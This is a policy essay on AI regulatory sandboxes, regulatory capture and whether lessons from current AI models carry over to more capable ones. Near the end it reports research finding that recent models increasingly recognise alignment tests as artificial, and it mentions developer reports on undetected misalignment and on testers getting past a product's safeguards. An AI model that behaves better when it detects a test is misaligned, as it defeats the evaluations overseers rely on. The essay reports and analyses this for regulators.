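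Hellmann and colleagues did find that after a company entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry and other start-ups there raised more money. One explanation is that companies can copy a regulatory solution. They give the example of Britain's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform, which agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same method. An arrangement with one company can therefore work like a rule for the whole industry, even without a formal rule. But the sandbox may also have attracted companies from industries that were about to grow anyway. Similarly, *Funding for fintechs* reports that financial technology companies raise more capital after their country sets up a sandbox, but a government that does this may also be trying to attract the industry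 in other ways.

None of these results shows that customers benefited. Cornelli and colleagues say their findings don't prove that sandboxes make society better off. Sandboxes often cost public money, and in 2020 it was too early to measure their effects on consumers or on the stability of the financial system. The FCA's follow-up still concentrates on companies. In preliminary research, the FCA (2026) found that about 71 per cent of past participants were still active in September 2026. It gives no survival rate for similar companies outside the sandbox, and is still investigating whether participants' original products have continued to operate.

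### Costs, borders and exemptions that lasted

Even if sandboxes help companies, regulators may be able to learn the same things with fewer resources. Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) cites a 2019 report by a United Nations adviser on financial inclusion and a research centre at Cambridge University. The report concluded that officials could settle most of the regulatory questions raised by sandbox tests without live testing. Often a company only needed someone to explain how the law applied to it, which an ordinary advice office can do. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would take.

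The finding is about early sandboxes, where most companies were applying new technology to familiar services. A regulator can answer some questions, such as whether a company needs a licence, from the law without running a trial. But nobody could have worked out from the statute that customers of the bill-paying assistant described at the start would begin approving payments without reading them. A regulator could save money by first separating legal questions from questions about behaviour, then running live tests only for those about behaviour.

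Live testing is harder still across borders. Allen describes a trial by the Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of regulators that wanted companies to be able to test one product in several countries. After applications opened in October 2020, 38 companies applied, nine passed the assessment, and two reached live testing. Applicants had to satisfy the entry rules of every country they chose, and the regulators leading the trial had to coordinate 23 authorities. By 2025 there had been no second round. This is discouraging for AI sandboxes because developers typically sell the same model in many countries at once.

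The most worrying case comes from Canada, where provincial securities regulators admitted cryptocurrency trading platforms to a sandbox. According to Allen's summary of research by the law professor Douglas Sarro, the platforms were supposed to comply fully with securities law when they left, but they still couldn't. The regulators let the exemptions continue rather than enforce the law, which would in effect have closed the businesses.

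Sarro also found that the regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one from traditional securities trading, or after it had hurt enough consumers to attract public attention. This fits the broader record, in which regulators generally handle familiar mechanisms of harm better than new ones. Direct access to new companies therefore did not help these officials much with new kinds of risk, which sandboxes are supposed to help regulators address.

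Crypto may be an extreme case. Allen argues that many crypto businesses make their money by avoiding rules that others follow, and such a company is unlikely ever to outgrow its exemption. But other sandboxes could run into the same difficulty. Once a company has employees and thousands of customers, ending its trial will hurt people who can complain, which is Collingridge's dilemma on a small scale. The FCA's exit plans reduce this problem by making a company work out how to close its test before the test begins.

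### Whether regulators learned anything

Allen concludes that ten years of studies have measured the benefits to participating companies but not whether regulation improved. She seems to be right about the economic studies, since capital, survival and patents are all outcomes for companies. A study of regulatory learning would need to trace a finding from a test into a rule and check whether that rule worked better than the old one.

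Her second objection is that the companies that volunteer for sandboxes are a skewed sample. A company that already complies with the law doesn't need a sandbox, and one that believes the law doesn't apply to it won't ask for supervision. Regulators then choose among the rest, often with few established criteria.

Suppose 100 companies of equal size sell automated financial advice. Sixty comply with the existing rules, and 2 per cent of their customers get bad advice. Twenty say the rules don't cover them, and 10 per cent of their customers get bad advice. The last 20 enter a sandbox, where the rate is 4 per cent. The market average is also 4 per cent, so the sandbox would give the regulator the right overall figure. But half of all the bad advice would come from the 20 companies that say the rules don't cover them, and the regulator would not learn why from the sandbox.

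Allen also has doubts about how close regulators become to the companies they supervise, which the next section covers. She thinks much of the learning probably happens in conversation, which doesn't require regulators to loosen any rules. The FCA's experience partly supports her, since it presumably could have learned about the refused bank accounts by asking start-ups. But it might not have known what to ask, and watching several companies fail to open an account is better evidence than receiving a complaint.

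The FCA has since run a sandbox cohort for companies that planned to issue UK stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually against an ordinary currency. The companies tested how the FCA's proposed requirements would work in practice, and the results were meant to inform its policy. In most sandbox tests the FCA works out which rules apply to a company's product, but this cohort tested the draft rules themselves, so a failed test could lead directly to a different draft. This is the best answer to Allen in the FCA's record, although the FCA doesn't name a requirement that it changed because of the cohort. The participants were also volunteers who intended to follow the new rules, so they could show whether a requirement was workable but not whether it would stop a dishonest issuer.

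Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock. Its second phase lasted from April 2025 to May 2026, according to GMJ News' *UK medicines regulator completes second phase of AI sandbox* (2026). MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) describes another sandbox, which the agency launched on 23 November. The agency is working with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments for the health service, to learn how they should both assess AI products for mental health. NICE can use the sandbox to try out new evaluation methods without affecting its real decisions.

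A regulator uses a sandbox like this to study its own methods, so the companies' success is not the main measure of its results. The sandbox could still suffer from the selection problem. The MHRA cites research suggesting that 37 per cent of adults have used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing, and notes that some of these chatbots may count as medical devices while others may not. A company whose chatbot has no official medical purpose has little reason to apply, even if many people use the chatbot as a therapist. The MHRA might therefore learn much more about carefully designed medical products than about the chatbots that most people talk to.

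### Sandboxes under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, every member state must set up at least one sandbox or take part in a joint one. Companies can develop and test AI systems there under a plan, agreed with the national authority, that covers the objectives, timetable, methods and safeguards. The authority must report every year to the EU's AI Office on results, incidents and lessons, and the reports can inform revisions of the law. They serve one of the sandboxes' official aims, "evidence-based regulatory learning", by giving the lessons a formal route to the people who can change the rules. The FCA had no such route for its early sandbox cohorts, but it needed one less because it writes many of its own rules.

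The EU sandboxes offer companies less relief than financial sandboxes have. Ahern explains that national authorities can't relax the Act's requirements, and that a company that completes a test gets no presumption that its product complies. The company can use documents from the test as evidence of compliance. If it follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it avoids administrative fines for breaking the Act during the test, but The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) points out that it remains liable for any damage to other people.

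These terms protect the public better than a waiver would. They also limit what officials can learn, because a sandbox that can't suspend a requirement can't show what would happen without it. It can still show that a requirement is unclear, expensive or impossible to test. That may be enough for now, since nobody has much experience applying the Act yet.

Ahern doubts that the sandboxes will attract many companies. They may worry about confidentiality, and they can prepare for the law in other ways, such as following official technical standards. Small businesses and start-ups get priority and free access, but some may lack the staff to handle an application and months of supervision. If authorities in different countries interpret the Act differently, companies might also look for the most lenient one.

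In May 2026 only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox. A regulation in force since 27 July has moved the deadline for the others from August 2026 to 2 August 2027 and postponed many of the duties that companies would want to test. As Buscemi and colleagues explain, the duties for one large group of "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants, now apply from 2 December 2027, four months after the new sandbox deadline. If a sandbox opened on the last permitted day, a six-month test in it would end after those duties took effect, so it could hardly influence them beforehand. Protection from fines is also worth little until the relevant duties apply. The sandboxes will probably do more to correct the Act after it applies than to prepare for it.

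Covenance, an Italian start-up, took part in a pilot under EUSAiR, an EU project that helps countries prepare their regulatory sandboxes. The company's AI agent helps businesses assess the privacy risks of handling personal data. EUSAiR's legal experts played the role of the national authority, and technical staff tested the agent in English, Italian and French.

The system's performance differed so much between languages that testing it in only one would have been misleading. Testers could also get past its safeguards at first, and Covenance added more. But the company had to pay for all the computing, which limited the number of tests. If that became normal, sandboxes would produce better evidence about rich companies than about poor ones. No privacy experts were available, so the testers had to assume which answers were correct. Buscemi and colleagues, some of whom worked on the pilot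 they describe, don't claim that it proves sandboxes are effective. The pilot is useful mainly because it exposed these problems with funding and expertise before most countries had built a sandbox.

### The SANDBOX Act in the United States

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would create a federal sandbox that works mainly through waivers. Companies could apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for relief from federal regulations that obstruct an AI product. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed four times, for up to ten years in total. Applicants would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers and explain how they would limit those risks. Congress would receive regular reports on the waivers and could use the reports to decide which regulations to change.

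Cruz argues that many regulations written before modern AI existed now keep useful products off the market without protecting anybody. He also says the bill would help the United States stay ahead of China. The consumer group Public Citizen objects that it would excuse companies from rules meant to protect the public and turn Americans into test subjects. Allen similarly argues that in financial sandboxes, conditions negotiated with a company are unlikely to protect people as well as the rules they replace, because the company may not understand the harm its product could do.

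The supporters reasonably argue that officials can't find out whether an old rule still does any good if everyone always follows it. Officials could find out by waiving the rule for some companies, keeping careful records, and comparing what happens to those companies' customers with what happens to customers of companies still under the rule. Without that comparison, Congress would mostly learn which rules companies dislike. A rule that prevents a serious accident once in five years might also look useless during a two-year waiver.

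A waiver that could last ten years is also hard to justify as an experiment. If the first four years don't show whether a rule is necessary, the next six probably won't either, unless the harm is very rare or slow to appear. Meanwhile, the company would be building a business that depends on the waiver, as the Canadian trading platforms did. Congress could improve the bill by requiring each applicant to state in advance which results would end the waiver.

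### Products built on models, and the models themselves

AI is now common in sandboxes. The FCA reports that 37 per cent of applications to its innovation services in 2026 involved AI, up from 31 per cent in 2025. But there seems to be no public record of a regulatory sandbox testing a frontier model itself. The tests with published details were of products that use AI for a particular purpose. Covenance compared an American language model with a European one, but only to decide which would work better inside its privacy tool.

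Such tests can still reveal problems that a test of the underlying model would miss. Buscemi and colleagues also worked with a bank in Luxembourg, outside any sandbox, to look for bias in its customer chatbot. The bank's customer service team wrote more than 100 test cases covering eleven characteristics, such as age and country of origin. The chatbot showed no overt discrimination, but its safety filters sometimes refused a request that mentioned one community and accepted an equivalent request that mentioned another. The bank decided to correct this but had no duty to report it, so a regulator could easily have never found out. In a sandbox, the authority would have seen the result and could have warned other banks.

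Sandbox results are the right kind of evidence for a rule about how banks, hospitals or employers use AI, but they are of little use for setting a capability threshold. A start-up that rents access to a model usually can't switch off the developer's safeguards to find out what the model could do without them. The developer may also replace the model during the test. And people testing a privacy tool or a bank's chatbot have little reason to check whether the model can design a weapon or break into a computer network.

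A European sandbox might get somewhat closer. The changes to the AI Act allow the AI Office to run its own sandbox alongside the national ones. In its original proposal of November 2025, the European Commission intended it mainly for AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a developer's own chatbot. The AI Office could then question the people who trained the model and ask for versions with different safeguards. However, the test would still begin with a product, and draft rules for the national sandboxes limit entry to systems that are not yet on the market. By the time a product entered the sandbox, the company's staff could have been using a powerful model internally for months.

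Frontier developers also have less reason to volunteer for a sandbox than financial start-ups did. Most companies in the FCA's sandbox needed the regulator's authorisation to do business, so they gained something valuable by taking part. In most countries, a frontier developer can release a model without anyone's permission. Protection from fines may not interest a developer that expects to comply, and better access to investors won't interest a developer that already has plenty of them. A sandbox would be much more attractive if developers needed approval to release their models, because it could be the quickest way to get it.

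The preview of GPT-5.6 had some features of a sandbox, including a small group of customers, a limited period and officials who followed the launch. It lacked public criteria for choosing the customers, a test plan that defined failure, and a final report. A government could ask for all three the next time it negotiates a limited release, without needing a new law. The preview lasted thirteen days, much shorter than the six months of the FCA's early test periods, but a good plan could make better use of the time.

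Some questions about frontier models don't belong in a live trial. The FCA could let companies experiment with payments because the companies could refund customers who lost money. Refunds would not help the victims of a biological attack, who would not have been customers in the first place. Officials should study model abilities that could contribute to such an attack in a secure laboratory, and use sandboxes to study how people behave with products whose failures can be put right.

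## How regulated companies can shape what regulators learn

Even when a regulator supervises a trial, it usually gets most of its evidence from the company running the trial. The company can therefore influence what the regulator learns, often without saying anything false. Economists and political scientists have long studied a related problem called regulatory capture, the steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry.

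### From buying rules to sharing an outlook

In his classic 1971 article, "The Theory of Economic Regulation", the economist George Stigler treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries buy. Governments can force people to pay taxes and follow rules, and companies can profit from that power through subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on rival products and fixed prices. In return, they offer campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party members. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, quote his thesis that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

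Voters seldom stop this because each of them has little at stake. If a rule moves $5 from each of 10 million people to one company, the company gains $50 million and has good reason to hire lobbyists, but few of those people will spend an evening reading about the rule to save $5.

Stigler's evidence was thin. He found that American states set stricter weight limits for lorries where rail freight journeys were short. Because railways competed with lorries mainly on short routes, he inferred that they were using the law against them. Carrigan and Coglianese offer another explanation, that rail journeys may be longer in thinly populated states, where heavy lorries also endanger fewer people. Stigler's theory also fitted badly with the deregulation of American airlines and road haulage that began in the late 1970s.

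Stigler describes companies that pay for what they want from regulators, but what Allen calls cognitive capture requires no payment. If officials hear about an industry mostly from the industry itself, and rarely from independent researchers or consumer groups, they may come to adopt its point of view. Complex technology makes this more likely, because officials without expertise of their own can't judge what companies tell them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the same difficulty as an argument against a central AI regulator, while Allen uses it to argue against sandboxes.

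Allen thinks a sandbox makes cognitive capture worse because the agency has picked the company and is partly responsible for its success. Citing Ahern, she says the regulator may then become a "cheerleader" for the company. Officials who want "their" companies to do well may also be reluctant to tell other regulators what went wrong in a trial. She compares this with the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators failed to discuss risks that cut across their separate areas.

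Allen argues from incentives and doesn't give an example of a sandbox regulator hiding a bad result. The FCA at first tended to judge its sandbox by how the companies fared, which fits her account, but its duty to promote competition might also explain this. Regulators could test the idea fairly easily by removing the company's name from the records of a finished trial, asking officials at another agency whether the product should go ahead, and checking whether the agency that ran the trial had been more generous.

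### Where companies' choices enter the evidence

A company that chooses its own tests can mislead a regulator with accurate results. Suppose a safeguard fails against 10 per cent of attacks, and the company tries 50 attacks. It has an 11 per cent chance of seeing two failures or fewer, and so of being able to report a failure rate of at most 4 per cent. If it runs eight such tests and reports only the best, the chance rises to 61 per cent. In medicine, as Carpenter and Ezell explain, outside scientists and statisticians routinely help to design, register and analyse trials, which makes it harder for a company to drop a disappointing one.

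The company also holds the data. Laws such as SB 53 let it decide much of what to disclose, and good news is the easiest thing to disclose. A regulator might read a dozen true accounts of a model helping doctors without learning how often it gave patients dangerous advice.

Outside evaluators could correct a company's account of its model, but they usually need the company's permission to test the model before release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raises the concern that auditors might lose early access if they share unflattering results. Testers did report unflattering results about GPT-5.6, so depending on a company for access doesn't always keep them quiet. But people who read testers' reports can't tell how many findings were softened or left out.

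Academic experts often depend on companies too. Universities tend to lack the computing power for research on large models, so researchers may choose topics that interest a company willing to provide it. A company can also gain influence without changing anyone's mind, by funding academics who already agree with it or inviting them onto advisory boards. These academics are sincere, but officials hear their view more often than its support among experts would justify.

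Finally, companies hire officials. People who write the first AI rules will have knowledge and contacts that companies want, and an official who hopes for a job in the industry has a reason not to make enemies there. Companies have also funded posts for technical staff in Congress. A former congressional staffer told Wei, Ezell and colleagues, for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. That could be because the new staff understand the subject better or because they have brought the industry's outlook with them, and outsiders would be unable to tell which.

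### What researchers have found in AI policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They asked how AI companies try to influence American policy on general-purpose AI. These were the channels that experts most often considered important:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | How it works |
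|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing research through money, computing power and jobs |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding some facts and publicising others |
| Status | 7 | Winning officials over through technical or social prestige |
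| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored content, joint events and ties with journalists |

Information management has the most direct effect on what a regulator can learn from a release. One expert gave the example of OpenAI disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. Agenda-setting can do as much damage because it affects which questions people ask. The former staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. An official who accepts the company's measure of safety has conceded part of the argument, even if the company's figures are correct.

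Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all, whereas Stigler expected established companies to seek rules that keep competitors out. Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought such barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

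The counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, not how well it works. The interviewer showed them a list of possible channels before asking which mattered, and the list may have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues contacted no current employees of general-purpose model developers, so the sample leaves out the people who know most about the companies' intentions. At the time of the interviews, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI, and several experts expected companies to hire more officials once such rules existed.

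When American agencies plan a rule, they usually invite written comments from the public, and some scholars worry that companies use these comments to overwhelm the agencies with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at around eight times the rate of businesses.

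Some of the gap may come from the method. The study counted citations and removed reports that commenters had attached, so a company that attached its own test results would seem to have offered little evidence. Companies with easy access to officials may also save their best material for private meetings. Still, if businesses were submitting large numbers of technical sources through this channel, the study would probably have found more of them.

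Tran and colleagues also found that about half of business comments cited the business's own research, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. But when businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities. The business figure rests on only 117 citations, and AI researchers of all kinds share papers before peer review. Still, the figure suggests that a regulator who relies on companies' research will often be reading work that no independent reviewer has approved.

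*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes 27 patterns of corporate capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The articles were published around the time of the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common patterns included the argument that regulation stifles innovation and contentious interpretations of existing laws.

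The list is a useful guide to where influence might occur, but the total is hard to interpret because it depends on what journalists chose to cover, and the articles come from periods when companies and governments were arguing about AI rules in public. A company that says a rule would slow innovation may be right even if it has selfish reasons for saying so. To call this capture, one would have to know whether the company's argument changed a policy and whether the public was worse off as a result.

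### What it takes to prove capture

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who wrote with Ezell about approval regulation, has proposed a much stricter standard with the historian David Moss. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, say that someone who alleges capture should:

- give an account of the public interest that other people could test and reject;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
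- show that the industry deliberately acted to bring this about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

The first of these is difficult because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket looking for it in the statutes that legislators have passed. On this view, an agency that repeatedly favours companies over the purposes in its statute has departed from a standard that legislators set.

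People often skip the third requirement. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that regulated railways. He expected the commission that enforced it to adopt "the business and railroad view of things" as it grew older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer predicted, not what the commission did.

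Three AI cases show how hard the standard is to meet. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites as an example of capture a white paper in which OpenAI urged European regulators to interpret the rules on high-risk general-purpose systems narrowly. The white paper is good evidence that OpenAI acted deliberately. The final AI Act doesn't treat a model as high-risk merely because it is general-purpose, which presumably suits OpenAI, but it gives developers of such models separate duties. Proving capture would require showing that a different text would have protected the public better, and that OpenAI's lobbying helped prevent that text from being adopted.

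The French AI company Mistral comes closer. Two experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the company and then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would exempt it from requirements. The Act does spare developers of open models some documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk. But many open-source programmers with no stake in Mistral also wanted an exemption, and openness has public benefits. The case meets the requirement of deliberate action, but it is unclear whether the lobbying caused the exemption or whether the exemption harms the public.

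The third case doesn't even show a change in policy. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a public policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. This may show that hiring an official gives a company access.

None of the three meets the full standard, but AI policy may still be subject to capture. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss real cases. They consider American airline regulation before the 1980s the nearest thing to a proven example, yet even there, no firm proof exists that the airlines' own efforts caused the policy. Private talks are even harder to judge. With GPT-5.6, the government never published what it first wanted from OpenAI, so outsiders can't tell whether the government gave anything up.

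The standard also excludes much of what Allen describes. Carpenter and Moss count a shared outlook as capture only if companies deliberately created it for their own benefit and it harmed the public. An official who absorbs the industry's view because nobody else contacts them would not count as captured, but would still learn the wrong lesson from a release. A government therefore shouldn't wait for proof of capture before it arranges independent tests, just as companies hire outside auditors without first establishing that their accountants are dishonest.

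A strict standard is more useful for deciding how drastic the response should be. Carpenter and Moss call capture "weak" if the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and "strong" if abolishing or entirely replacing the rule would be better. Weak capture calls for repairs, and they expect it to be fairly common. They also warn of "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cautions that legislators who hurry to protect people from AI may expose them to capture instead. The warning is fair, but companies can also benefit from delay, and the experts in the 2024 interviews worried more about weak rules than about excessive ones.

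### Favouring large companies without capture

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) shows mathematically that a regulator could approve the biggest companies' products faster than everyone else's even if it were neutral and no company had any political influence. If a future AI regulator approved models from the biggest developers in half the time it took for everyone else, many people would suspect capture, but the difference alone wouldn't prove it.

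He models a regulator, based on the American drug agency, that watches a series of trials and has to decide when to stop and approve the product. The harm it has observed by time *t* is

X(*t*) = μ*t* + σz(*t*),

where μ is the product's true danger and σz(*t*) is random noise, with a variance of σ²*t*. Dividing by *t* gives an estimate of the danger with a variance of σ²/*t*. The longer the regulator waits, the better its estimate becomes, but each extra month teaches it less than the one before.

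A simplified version shows why it helps to be familiar. Suppose the regulator's initial uncertainty about a product has a variance of *v*, and it decides once the trials have reduced this to *w*. If its beliefs follow a normal distribution, this takes

*t* = σ²(1/*w* − 1/*v*).

If σ² is 12, *w* is 1 and time is measured in months, a newcomer the regulator knows little about (*v* = 4) waits nine months, while a company the regulator knows better from its earlier products (*v* = 2) waits six. The regulator in Carpenter's full model uses a more complicated rule, weighing the benefit of approval against the risk to its reputation and the value of learning more. Familiar companies still get faster decisions in that model, even if their reputation for safety is below average.

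Large companies have two other advantages in his account. They often reach a market first, when patients with no existing treatment are pressing the agency to approve one, so a better product that arrives later may wait longer for approval. They can also survive delays that might bankrupt a start-up. Studies of the US Food and Drug Administration have found that companies with more employees and more applications get faster approvals. Both capture and neutral learning predict this pattern, so we can't use it to tell which one is the cause.

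An AI regulator with approval powers would probably behave in the same way, since it would see many models from a few large developers and perhaps one from a start-up. To test for capture, researchers could compare companies with equal experience of the process and check whether those that spend more on lobbying get faster decisions. The regulator could reduce established developers' advantage by spending more of its testing budget on newcomers. That would be fairer and would keep the regulator from learning about AI only from the companies it already knows.

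### What each remedy changes

Moss and Carpenter stress in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that regulatory capture varies in degree and kind across agencies. A remedy for one kind of influence may do nothing about another, so it helps to ask what each remedy would change.

A government with its own technical staff can interpret the evidence itself. These staff can ask why a company ran one test and not another, and they can repeat the important tests, but they can't examine data the company withholds. The government has to pay their salaries, because company funding would bring back some of the company's influence. It could also limit the jobs they may take afterwards, but strict limits would deter some of the experts it needs. One expert in the 2024 interviews said that the ethics offices that review such moves often know too little about the AI industry to judge them. Training those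 offices may therefore be a better first step.

If a company couldn't withdraw an evaluator's access, the evaluator would have less to lose by reporting bad news. A law could guarantee access for a fixed term and let only the regulator end it early, for a stated reason such as leaking secrets. The evaluator's income would need similar protection, because the company may still decline to hire the evaluator again. Paying evaluators from a common fund that all developers contribute to would solve this. Evaluators who work inside one company for years may also come to share its outlook, as Allen fears sandbox regulators will, so they should probably move between companies.

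A company that decides who gets early access to its model will tend to choose friendly customers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommends that a "staged release board", or federal auditors, choose the people and organisations instead. A neutral board could invite the company's critics or fill some of the places by lottery, and the people it chose would have less reason to fear losing access if they embarrassed the company. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, proposed a related review board for the narrower purpose of encouraging common norms on giving outside researchers access to models, data and code.

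A company could also set up its own ethics board. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) suggests that such a board could oversee releases and commission outside reviews, and notes that its value depends on its expertise, its resources and whether its decisions are binding. The board might catch mistakes before release, but the company would still choose the people who select the testers. Even a neutral board would need its own budget and published criteria, or companies would try to influence its members instead. It would also have little influence over tests that a company finished before the release began.

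Requiring companies to publish their evidence lets outsiders check it. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would curb companies' influence, and one expected disclosing lobbyists' meetings to help only slightly. Requiring companies to register safety tests before running them could do more. In the eight-test example, the regulator would know that seven results were missing and could ask for them. Some results would help attackers or competitors, so the company could send those to the regulator in full and publish only a summary. However, registration wouldn't stop a company from designing eight easy tests, and somebody in government would still have to read the plans.

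Consulting groups outside industry is the most direct answer to cognitive capture, because it changes whose views officials hear. One European expert thought the stage before officials draft a law might matter most, because that is when they decide what the problem is. The study of public comments suggests that universities and civil society groups would bring a good deal of evidence. But outside groups have their own interests too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies among the groups whose livelihoods AI may threaten. More consultation would also slow rulemaking. Above all, outside groups can comment only on what they can see. A university can't point out a flaw in a company's usage logs unless the company or the regulator gives it access to them.

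## Whether lessons carry over to more capable models

Even if a regulator obtains a complete and honest record of how people used a model, the developer will probably replace that model within months. The regulator wants to write a rule for the replacement, and what it can infer from the record depends on how much the two models have in common and how long the rule takes to introduce.

### The argument from continuity

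The usual reason to expect lessons to carry over is that AI models improve gradually. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to "learn from the current system". If the next model differs only a little from the current one, it should fail in similar ways, though perhaps more often or more seriously. Safeguards tuned on the current model should then mostly work on the next, and developers should notice the gaps while the damage is still small.

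OpenAI itself describes insights from earlier models, or from different training methods, as "useful but not definitive" for future systems. It also says that some future models may be too risky for wide release, and that it might instead test them in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release only tools the AI has developed. Regulators would then learn little from public releases about the models that worry them most.

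Anthropic relies on similar reasoning when it assesses its own models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, where misalignment means pursuing aims the developer did not intend. One of the four grounds for this conclusion is Anthropic's experience with earlier models. The report also lists the limits of the assessment, including that abilities and tendencies might "change suddenly with scale".

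Such experience can also lower a developer's confidence. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, citing recent disclosures about how the company's models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. This is how the argument from continuity ought to work, since bad news about some models made the company less sure of the next ones.

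### Where continuity breaks down

A model's general ability can improve smoothly while a particular ability seems to appear suddenly. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and the model has to get every one right. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will finish the job about once in 200 attempts. At 99 per cent, it will finish about 60 per cent of the time. A regulator who studied only the first model might reasonably conclude that AI could not do the job, but the second model could do it without any breakthrough in between.

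Developers have trouble forecasting particular abilities even when they can forecast general progress. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) examines this problem on multiple-choice tests, where a model's score depends on whether it gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong answers listed. To predict a larger model's score, a forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change, as well as that of the right one. The researchers think this may be possible, so forecasts could improve.

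A new training method can also break the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared progress on four measures of ability. On three of them, separate trend lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. The three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where software can check answers. That suits reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results.

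The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for these conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. Still, lessons about code will probably go out of date sooner than lessons about work that software can't grade.

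Finally, a newer model may behave better in tests because it recognises them. In November 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the alignment tests from the capability tests, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. If a new model scores better on an alignment test than its predecessor, officials can't be sure whether it behaves better or just spots the test more often. This is a reason to study real use, which has no fake setting to notice, although real users seldom create the extreme situations that alignment tests are designed to explore.

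### The safety buffer

Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed quarterly reports, accepts that a company can use results from one model as evidence about a later one, as long as progress is slow and continuous enough and the company's safeguards have a safety buffer. He would like the buffer to cover any model the company has a reasonable chance of training within the next several months, ideally the next six.

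The same idea applies to a regulator that wants to turn a lesson into a rule. The lesson stays in range if

*g* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂) ≤ *B*.

Here *t*₁ is the time it takes to observe the model and *t*₂ the time it takes to make a rule and bring it into force. *B* is the safety buffer, measured in months of progress at the pace the developer assumed when setting it. *g* is the actual pace divided by the assumed pace, so it equals 1 if progress goes as expected and 2 if models improve twice as fast.

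Suppose the buffer is six months, observation takes three months, and bringing a law into force takes 18 months, which is how long most of the SAFE AI Act would take to start. At the expected pace, models will have advanced by 21 months when the law applies, putting them 15 months beyond the range of the lesson. During those 15 months, developers could be running models that the old safeguards can't handle and the new rule doesn't yet cover.

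| Pace (*g*) | Observation | Rulemaking | Progress by the time the rule applies | Against a six-month buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 18 months | 21 months | 15 months out of range |
| 1 | 3 months | 2 months | 5 months | In range |
| 2 | 3 months | 2 months | 10 months | 4 months out of range |
| 2 | 3 months | 18 months | 42 months | 36 months out of range |

So an agency that can change a rule in two months would stay in range at the expected pace but not at twice that pace. At *g* = 2, three months of observation alone would use up the whole buffer.

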